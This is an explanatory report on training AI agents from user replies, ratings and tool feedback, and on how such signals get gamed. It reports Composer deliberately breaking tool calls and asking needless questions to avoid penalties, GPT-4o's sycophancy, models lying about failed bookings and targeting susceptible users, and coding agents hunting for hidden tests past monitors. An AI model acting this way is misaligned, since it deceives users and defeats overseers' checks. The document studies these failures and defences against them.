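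Choosing a grader from another model family may help, but the evidence is limited. In *iOSWorld* (2026), larger graders and graders from the agent's own family did not agree more with people on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, a Gemini model agreed with people slightly more than a grader from the agent's own family did. These overall agreement figures can't rule out a few shared errors like the tax rule.

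### Learning from a user's reply

A grade compresses a run or a step into a number, whereas a user's reply often identifies what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published in March 2026, uses the reply without a separate grader. The model scores its own earlier answer again:

1. The model answers a request *x*, and the developer records the probability it gave to each token *yᵢ* (a word or piece of a word).
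2. The user replies with a message *o*.
3. The developer adds the reply to the original prompt, marked as a future message from the user, and calculates the probability the same model now gives to each token of the same answer. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities becomes that token's advantage:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

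5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, when the model sees only the original request.

This is called self-distillation because the model with the reply acts as a teacher for the same model without it. In the earlier example, a user asked whether water is wet, the model answered "YES, water is wet," and the user complained that they had wanted only YES or NO. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

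| Token | Before the reply | After the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model went on instead of stopping. Once the comma is there, the words after it are almost as likely as before. A single reward of −1 for the whole answer would have penalized the correct "YES" as well.

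If the user changes the subject, the reply barely affects the probabilities and the advantages stay close to zero. In one example, a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, and the model learned almost nothing from the second request.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations with real users, which contained about 50,000 replies. The conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision.

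| Model | Answers preferred by a model judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and chance could explain some of them, but all four models improved on the first two measures. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the data were off-policy. Training Qwen3-4B to reproduce those answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying them. When Qwen3-8B was trained on unfiltered conversations, its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7, but its score on hard maths and coding fell to 13.4.

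The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. This adaptability is also a risk because, according to the paper, users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Scores and hints from the next event

An agent gets a response from a user or a tool after nearly every action. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues use a judge model to turn each response into a score of +1, −1 or 0. The judge votes several times, and the majority vote becomes the score. The judge also decides whether the response contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't, but "you should have checked the file first" does, and the judge shortens it to a hint. The agent's model then scores its action again with the hint in the prompt, much as in the YES or NO example.

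The researchers counted how many sessions the model took to satisfy a simulated user's preferences from the first message three times in a row.

| Method | One model shared by three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Two memory systems, without training | 14.5 and 14.9 | 15.1 and 15.1 |

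Scores and hints work better together, because every judged response gets a score but only some get a hint. But when each user had a separate model, training was no faster than storing notes about what the user liked. The preferences were also simple, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens.

A poor hint can cancel the benefit. In a test with a larger model, picking a hint at random from several candidates took 16.1 sessions, about the same as using scores alone (15.8). Picking the hint that left most of the model's likely next tokens unchanged took 12.4 sessions. The researchers also cap the advantage of any one token, because a hint can make a token thousands of times less probable, and that token could otherwise dominate the update.

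For longer tasks, Wang and colleagues add the average of the judge's votes on each step to the final result. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve maths problems, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operated a graphical interface. They tested the second agent on its training tasks.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar use of hints, but only at chosen turns. When the model calls an unavailable tool, Cursor inserts a reminder at that turn listing the available tools. With the reminder, the model gives less probability to the wrong tool and more to a valid one. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities without the reminder, at that turn only. In the opening example, this would discourage the one bad call, while the run's reward still applied to the whole run. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication,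 but doesn't report how much it contributed to the model's improvement.

### When the reply teaches the wrong lesson

A reply can mix a correction with a preference and a new request. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each reply into parts and ask what each part implies about the original task. Suppose a programmer writes, after an agent fixes an invoice, "You forgot to convert the amounts. Add a comment on the formula, and then update the logo." Any correct fix has to convert the amounts, so the agent should learn to do that by default. A fix can be correct without the comment, and the logo is a new task unrelated to the fix. Training on the whole message could teach the agent to add comments for everyone or change logos when it fixes invoices.

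Li and colleagues use self-distillation only for the required parts. A second component learns when an optional refinement suits a new task and whether the answer already includes it.

A clear correction can fail to teach an agent anything if the agent never produces the right behaviour on its own. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, took maths problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. Rescoring the model's unaided answers with helpful information in the prompt barely improved it, but training it on answers it wrote with that information helped a lot. In another test, the model learned invented facts with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. Longer answers took longer to learn, because the model must produce the start of an answer before rescoring can teach it what comes next.

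The proposed remedy is to find the faulty stretch of a run, have the model rewrite only that stretch using the extra information, and train on the rewrite. This beat the strongest alternative by 7.46% on household tasks and 5.60% on online shopping. Like a short takeover by a teacher, the rewrite starts from a state the agent reached itself.

Another weakness of tool results is that they usually show what happened but not what to do. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found only modest gains from rescoring actions after the model had seen the tool's response. With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 2.3 percentage points below GRPO on customer-service tasks and 7.1 points below it on tasks across several apps, although GRPO had the advantage of task rewards. When the model also trained to predict each response before seeing it, it scored 4.1 and 3.6 points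 above GRPO, respectively.

### Luck and facts the agent couldn't have known

One objection to all of these methods is that grading in hindsight can reward luck. Suppose an office agent has to get a supplier to confirm a delivery date. It sends one email in each of 100 runs, and the supplier confirms in 20 of them. The developer stores each run twice, once with its original goal and once with whatever it achieved. The 20 lucky runs then count twice as successes at getting a confirmation. The other 80 count once as failures at getting a confirmation and once as successes at sending an email. In the stored data, one email appears to get a confirmation in 40 of 120 cases, or 33%, when the true rate is 20%.

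Ordinary outcome rewards also credit luck, but they score lucky and unlucky runs the same way, so the errors average out. A developer can keep the errors averaging out by relabelling runs only with results the agent controlled, such as sending the email. This problem doesn't arise with switches, because flipping one always has the same effect.

A developer can test a model grader for the same fault by showing it identical steps with different endings, much as Mohammadi pairs faulty runs with clean ones. If the grade for an early step changes with the ending, the developer could hide the ending from the grader. But the ending may contain the only evidence of a real mistake, as when a customer reports three weeks later that credit notes are wrong. The grader then has to decide whether the agent could have found the problem at the time.

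Corrections can also depend on facts the agent could not have known. Suppose it reads the firm's settings file, finds that exchange rates come from provider A, and uses A. The programmer replies, "We switched to provider B this morning." Rescoring with that reply penalizes the mention of A, although A was the right choice given the file. This may do little harm across many customers, because some replies will name B and others C or D, so no provider will gain much.

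The effect on the agent's decision to read the file is more serious. Once the reply is in the prompt, the model doesn't need the file to identify the provider. If the probability of reading the file falls from 70% to 20% as a result, that step gets an advantage of log(0.2 / 0.7), or −1.25. Replies naming C or D have the same effect, so this error doesn't average out, and the agent learns to skip a check it needs.

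One answer is to restrict hints to what the agent could have known. Cursor's reminder meets this condition, since the agent could have known which tools it had. Li and colleagues count a correction as required only if someone could infer it from the original task, which rules out this morning's change of provider. A developer could also replace the fact in a hint with a way of finding it, such as "confirm that the settings are current before choosing a provider". Writing that hint requires judging what the agent could have found out at that step, and graders tend to agree with people less about process than about outcomes.

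## How signals are gamed once they are optimised

A signal that tracks the quality of past work can still be a poor target for training. For example, programmers may keep an agent's good edits more often than its bad ones, but an agent trained to get its edits kept will also learn ways to do so without making them better, which is called reward hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the agent before training. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of the paper's examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate simulated traffic. When cars drive as people do, a higher average speed correlates with shorter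 journeys. The self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The same thing can happen with kept edits. Suppose an agent responds to bug reports in three ways.

| Response | Share of past runs | Edits kept | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fix | 59% | 80% | 80% |
| Hasty fix | 40% | 40% | 30% |
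| Harmless comment in the code | 1% | 95% | 0% |

In past runs, a response's keep rate correlates at 0.92 with how often it fixes the bug. But an agent that maximises kept edits will write only comments. Its keep rate rises from 64% to 95%, while the share of bugs it fixes falls from 59% to zero. Comments were too rare in the past runs to affect the correlation much.

An agent can exploit the measuring system, the person judging the work, or the choice of which work counts. When fixing the invoice bug, it could alter the tests, falsely tell the programmer it had checked both currencies, or avoid the hard part so that there is no edit to reject. Meta's chatbot learned to exploit people's reactions by saying affectionate goodbyes. Composer twice learned to change which work counted.

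### Two exploits in Composer

Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained broken tool calls, which don't run. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to write a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, so it never received the negative reward.

A discarded run can't reinforce anything directly, so the behaviour presumably spread through the runs that remained. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and training uses the reward itself as the advantage. If the agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, the average reward for a real attempt is −0.6, so training makes real attempts less likely. Broken calls receive no penalty, so they gain some of the probability that real attempts lose. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average reward is +0.6 and real attempts become more likely.

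When broken calls are left out of the data, the data look better as the agent gets worse. If an agent attempts 80 easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 20 hard ones with a 20% success rate, it completes 76 of the 100. If it instead makes broken calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 72, but the success rate in the remaining data is 90%. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If success earns +1 and failure earns −1, a broken call on a hard task would then earn −1, which is worse than the average of −0.6 for attempting the task.

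In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

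Suppose a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An agent then scores higher on average by asking whenever its edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept, even if the request is clear. Scoring each question −0.2 lowers the threshold to 40%, but also discourages questions the agent needs to ask. A developer could instead give a question some of the reward for the edit that follows the user's answer.

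### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began a full rollback four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes user ratings as one of several causes of sycophancy in a model update. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed.

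Changing how signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 for ratings and 0.2 for accuracy, and a frank one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the frank answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60. With weights of 0.7 on ratings and 0.3 on accuracy, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between answers and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs up would probably do well on such a test, so the good result was weak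 evidence that the model had improved.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should reduce the reward for flattery, although long-term signals are slow and hard to trace to particular answers. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, even when A/B tests look good.

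### Models that target susceptible users

Months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
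|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the booking task, users couldn't see that the tool had failed. In one version of the therapy task, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and behave properly with the rest. Treating everyone the same way would have earned less reward, because most users marked harmful encouragement down. The susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the model also targeted them when the descriptions left this out.

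Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model veto harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, the veto stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters with GRPO and again found models targeting susceptible users, who made up half of the simulated users. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy task (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in the advice task (+0.81) and the political task (+0.72). Telling the model in the advice task that it was a therapist removed the link between size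 and exploitation. When the prompt stated which users were susceptible and their writing style no longer set them apart, the results were close to those in the therapy task. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but also to be better at recognising users who want approval.

Safety training gave some protection, because GRPO can reinforce only responses that a model already writes. But this protection failed for one model with 4 billion parameters, which showed no targeting at first and ended up targeting more than the two smallest models in its family.

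Neither study involved real users, so they show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. Agents may also learn to exploit a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found signs that agents had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from one predictable simulator, and that more varied replies reduced the problem.

### Whether real users are harder to cheat

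Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, from the way Cursor collects data to the reward formula, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Each attempted hack then serves as a bug report. This only works if users want the task done and notice when it isn't, their reaction affects the reward, and the developer sees the pattern.

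How often users need to catch a cheat depends on how hard the task is. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and success earns 1 and failure −1. A cheat earns 1 unless the reward registers it as a failure, which happens with probability *c*. Cheating pays if:

1 − 2c > 2p − 1, or c < 1 − p

If the agent would succeed 60% of the time without cheating, users only have to catch 40% of cheats to remove the incentive to cheat. If it would succeed only 20% of the time, they have to catch 80%.

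People who use a coding agent at work mostly want the task done. The GPT-4o episode shows that they also like being agreed with, and a few may have other aims. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how users with no special access could plant false knowledge in a model just by rating its outputs.

Users notice a program that won't start, but they can miss faults that appear later. The fault in the credit notes surfaced three weeks after the programmer had accepted the fix. Users also miss problems in what they don't read, as when the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. However, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who recognised the model's flattery and then used it only for practical tasks.

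Those users may never have given a thumbs down, so their reaction could easily have failed to reach the reward. Both Composer exploits also worked because a broken tool call or a needless question could annoy a user without the reward reflecting it. If users notice 70% of cheats and 70% of their reactions reach the reward, *c* is only 49%, and cheating still has a higher expected reward than honest work on any task with an honest success rate below 51%.

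Cursor could see Composer's editing rate fall because the behaviour affected users broadly. Behaviour aimed at 2% of users would barely change an average. Live checks can still reveal things that tests miss, and Cursor says its live checks catch output that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to a developer. The argument therefore holds best for failures that most users run into while still working with the agent. It barely applies to faults that appear later, or to answers that people enjoy but shouldn't trust.

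### How test-based rewards compare

Agents still often exploit tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models coding problems in an environment that couldn't leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers, by searching the project's history for the official fix, inspecting the stored version data directly, or looking through the file system for hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where models also gain the most from cheating, according to the calculation above. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that did leak answers.

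Cursor found similar tricks while training Composer 2.5 on tasks to rebuild deleted features. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there, a problem that training on real work avoids.

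The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports the effect of monitoring an agent's whole run during training and penalizing suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix. The results are averages over three sets of coding tasks.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes tests, no suspicious step | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes tests, suspicious step | 28.6% | 0.6% |
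| Passes tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheats more. However, the monitor also determined what counted as suspicious, so any trick it missed would be counted in the first row. During training, an AI reviewer regularly read new runs and added any recurring trick to the monitor's list.

Researchers can repeat and confirm a test hack without involving users. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts a hack as confirmed only if the code contains a known trick, passes the ordinary grader and fails a stricter one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants flaws in 89 tasks so that software can detect when an agent exploits them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) attacked its own graders during development.

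Deciding whether an agent cheated still takes judgement in some cases. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. Its work didn't meet the requirements, but that isn't evidence of cheating.

| What the agent exploits | Finding it | Repairing it | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
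| Tests | Read the run and grade it again more strictly | Fix the grader, then look for the next trick | Run the same task again |
| Which live work counts | Watch totals such as the editing rate | Change the reward and collect new data | Rescore old logs, but users' later responses may differ |
| A person's judgement | Have others review the work, including for small groups of users | Reduce the weight on that judgement or add other evidence | Recruit new people or rely on a simulator |

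Test hacks are usually the easiest to find and by far the easiest to repeat. Either kind of reward can be simple to fix when the flaw is in the developer's own code, as with Composer's broken calls. None of these studies measures how often the same model cheats under each kind of reward, so they don't show whether training on signals from users leads to less cheating overall.

### Defences

Combining several signals helps when a trick that raises one leaves another unchanged. For example, a harmless code comment gets kept but doesn't make a failing test pass. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited over-optimisation of love reactions. Adding signals can also weaken a good one, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A developer can reduce that risk by counting a rating only when the work also passes its tests. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for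 love reactions and helpfulness.

Delayed audits can catch faults that users miss at first. Suppose an expert checks a random 5% of jobs after three weeks and recognises every cheat, while users notice none. On a task with a 20% honest success rate, the penalty for a cheat would have to exceed 31 for honest work to earn a higher average reward than cheating. Such a large penalty on so few runs would make training very noisy, so audits are probably more useful for finding flaws in the reward, which the developer can then fix for every job.

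A developer can also limit how far training moves the model from its base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting change in true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Here *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. χ² measures how far behaviour has moved. It is the ratio of new to old frequency for each situation-action pair, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

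In the opening example, suppose training raises careful fixes from 59% to 80% of runs, lowers hasty ones to 19% and leaves comments at 1%. χ² is then 0.185, and the bound guarantees that the agent fixes at least 7 percentage points more bugs. The actual gain is 10.5 points. If the agent instead writes only comments, χ² is 99 and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. In practice, the developer would have to estimate *r* from audited work, because it can't observe the true reward directly.

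Language-model training usually limits changes in the probability of each action. Over a long run, small changes at each step can add up and lead the agent into very different situations. One paper tested this in a simulation where a policy controls diabetes patients' insulin and the proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better), and training without a limit lowered it to −599. Training with the usual limit on actions gave −73.4, while a χ² limit on both situations and actions gave −47.6. The choice of limit may matter for long-horizon agents too, although the paper's only language-model test used single responses. A developer that releases a new version every five hours should also measure how far each version has moved from a fixed older one, since many small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

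Outcomes not used in training provide a separate check on a signal. The Qwen Team trained a model on senior engineers' reactions to a coding assistant, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are graded in other ways. It solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same conversations without the reactions. This is good evidence that the reactions reflected real quality. It doesn't test whether they would still do so under repeated live training, because the model learned from stored conversations and could not influence the engineers.

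For live training, a developer could hold out confirmed faults in merged code as an outcome. If kept edits and confirmed faults both rise, the agent may have learned to make its mistakes harder to notice. The check loses value if the developer trains on it, as happened with Williams and colleagues' filter, which the model learned to get around. Choosing every release by the same held-out measure also gradually optimises for it, so the developer should keep at least one outcome for occasional audits only.

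## Which kinds of work give fast and clear signals

A developer can train on an outcome, or hold it back for audits, only if the work produces one that is soon enough and clear enough to use. Five questions help to predict whether it will:

1. How soon does the result show? A wrong invoice total may come to light the same day, while a poor choice of supplier may take a year to cause trouble.
2. How clearly can someone judge it? Two accountants are more likely to agree about a total than two editors are about an essay.
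3. How far does it depend on the agent? A sale also depends on the product and its price.
4. How often do similar tasks recur? A support agent may handle thousands of refunds, but few companies merge with another more than once or twice.
5. Can the agent repeat an attempt safely? It can rewrite code in an isolated copy, but it can't take back an email.

A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. If similar tasks recur often, the effects of chance average out. If the agent can repeat a task, the developer can compare attempts of equal difficulty. Neither helps when everyone who judges the work makes the same mistake.

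The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has a shorter list, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy argues that AI can learn to do a task very well if it can practise it. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the agent can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (software can score each one). The invoice bug with hidden tests meets all three conditions. Fixing the same bug in the firm's live code fails at least the first two, because the firm wants only one fix.

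### Patel's argument and the example of computer use

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that "grindability", the chance to attempt a task over and over in parallel, matters as much as checkability. The argument has four steps:

1. Models learn little from each attempt during training, so they need a huge number of attempts.
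2. The attempts have to start from the same state, so that training can isolate what made the difference.
3. Much valuable work, such as building a business, can't be restarted.
4. Models will therefore improve slowly at such work, even where the result is easy to check, until they can learn from far fewer examples.

Patel's main evidence is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. The results are easy to check, such as whether an order went through, yet Patel saw much slower progress than in coding or maths. One reason may be that early training includes little good visual data. Patel thinks people underrate another reason: a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a codebase, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same checkout. Developers could build copies of popular sites and apps, but this took a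 lot of labour. Patel expected rapid progress once AI could build accurate copies itself.

By late 2026, progress on short computer tasks was no longer slow. When researchers launched *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks, people could complete about 72% of them and the best model 12%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a general-purpose model at 86% and the best agent at 90%.

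Agents still struggle with longer jobs. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints on average, according to Epoch AI. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model earned 72.6% of the marks at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, though with modified tasks and grading. Fable fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, so it must have earned about 62% of the marks on the others. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another test of long professional workflows, with a pass rate of 47.5%.

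These results fit Patel's prediction that computer use would improve once developers could make it repeatable, but they don't show that copied apps caused the improvement. OpenAI credits Astra's professional skills partly to targeted training for professional environments, but doesn't say how much each part of the training contributed. The tests also run largely in environments researchers can reset, so they are weak evidence about work that can't be restarted, the subject of Patel's conclusion.

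### Whether skills from checkable tasks carry over

The large AI companies are betting that Patel's last step is wrong. In Patel's account of the bet, a model that trains on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It could then learn the details of a particular job from what it reads while doing it, without changing its weights. Slow learning during training would matter little, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

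Patel calls this an open empirical question but has doubts, partly because of a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel asks why skills would carry over from office exercises to running a company if they don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, but admits that this may read too much into the remark.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more sceptical. Reed notes that an engineer at the company Mechanize may spend a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model, and argues that this would be unnecessary if skills carried over well between tasks. That doesn't quite follow, since a company might pay for the week's work even if most skills carried over. Reed's other argument seems stronger. Coding models could learn from the code itself on GitHub, but for most jobs,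 such as closing a funding round, the written record consists of descriptions and advice. Simulation can't replace the missing data if success depends on what customers want, because nobody knows that until someone offers them the product.

The economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia model a middle position in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). In their model, doing a task produces data about it, some of which also helps with similar tasks. If this spillover is strong, data from existing tasks is enough to automate new ones soon after they appear. Even so, the paper proves that automation can be surprisingly slow and leave a long tail of tasks to people. The model can't settle the dispute because that depends on how strong the spillover is in practice.

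### Nine kinds of work compared

The entries below are rough judgements about typical tasks.

| Work | How soon | How clear | What else affects the result | How often similar tasks recur | Safe to repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Seconds | Fairly, though people accept faulty code | The programmer's habits | Constantly | Yes, in a copy |
| Software maintenance | Minutes for tests, weeks for hidden faults | Fairly, where good tests exist | Reviewers and the state of the code | Often | Yes, in a copy |
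| Customer support | Minutes to days | Partly, because many customers leave in silence | Company policy and the customer's patience | Constantly | Only with simulated customers |
| Advertising copy | Hours to days | Clicks are clear, their value less so | The product, picture and audience | Constantly | Yes, by showing versions to different people |
| Sales | Days to months | Yes, the customer buys or doesn't | Price, product and competitors | Often for small sales, rarely for large ones | Not with the same customer |
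| Trading | Seconds to months | Profit is exact, skill is hard to see | Mostly luck | Constantly | Only on past prices, which don't react |
| Legal work | Minutes for a citation, years for a lawsuit | From very clear to openly disputed | The facts, the judge and the other side | Often for routine documents | Drafts yes, trials no |
| Medical care | Minutes to years | Clear for some tests, less so for quality of life | The illness and the patient's circumstances | Often for common conditions | Only on simulated cases or old records |
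| General management | Months to years | Seldom | The market, the staff and earlier decisions | Rarely | No |

Trading illustrates why a fast result isn't necessarily a clear one. Suppose a good strategy earns 0.05% a day on average, about 13% a year, and its daily result typically varies by 1%. It makes money on 52% of days, whereas a strategy that picks trades at random makes money on 50% (ignoring costs). If an agent is equally likely to be using either strategy, one profitable day raises the chance that it is using the good one from 50% to 51%. The good strategy would still lose money in about one year in five. To have an 80% chance of telling it apart from luck at the usual 5% level, a developer would need:

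(2.8 × 1 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 trading days

That is about 12 years. A firm that made thousands of small, unrelated trades a day would find out much sooner, because it would have many more independent results. Ten thousand trades that all lose money when interest rates rise would hardly help, because their results are not independent.

Most occupations include some tasks with fast, clear signals and others with slow or unclear ones. A lawyer may check whether the cases cited in a brief exist, which takes minutes and has a definite answer. The same lawyer may advise a client to settle instead of going to trial, and if the client settles, nobody will see how the trial would have ended. An agent could get excellent training on the first task and almost none on the second, so a single rating for "legal work" would be misleading.

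A clear judgement may also cost too much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts a result as verifiable only if an expert can check it within an acceptable time and for less than someone is willing to pay. If an agent drafts a contract for $20 and a lawyer charges $2,000 to check it, a client with a small deal may sign it without a check. The developer then gets no verdict on the agent's work.

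### Training an ad writer on clicks

Advertising copy does well on most of the five questions, and Meta has tested training on it at scale. When an advertiser writes an ad on Facebook, Meta's tool suggests other wordings, and the advertiser can run up to five versions at once. An earlier model behind the tool was trained to imitate rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version, AdLlama, which was trained on how often people click on ads.

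A reward model was first trained on old ads where the advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture, title and targeting. It learned to predict which of two texts had the higher click rate. Comparing texts within one ad removes the effect of the product and the picture, much as GRPO removes the effect of task difficulty by comparing attempts at the same task. A reward model trained to predict each text's click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's system favours versions that perform well, so the two texts may have reached somewhat different people.

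The language model then trained to maximise:

predicted score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

The last term was necessary because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be small.

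Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, while creating about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. It may also explain part of the extra clicks, even if the average text is no better, because Meta's system can pick the best performer from a larger set.

Advertisers mostly want sales, but purchases are too rare and noisy to train on. By Lehr's rule, distinguishing click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% takes about 120,000 views of each text. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative difference in purchases would take about 6.4 million views of each. Clicks are a much more practical signal, but a text can attract clicks from people who will never buy, and the experiment didn't measure sales. Meta trained AdLlama only once, on ads that people had written. Repeated training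 on responses to its own ads would give a model more chances to find misleading wording that attracts clicks.

### Checking office work by its final records

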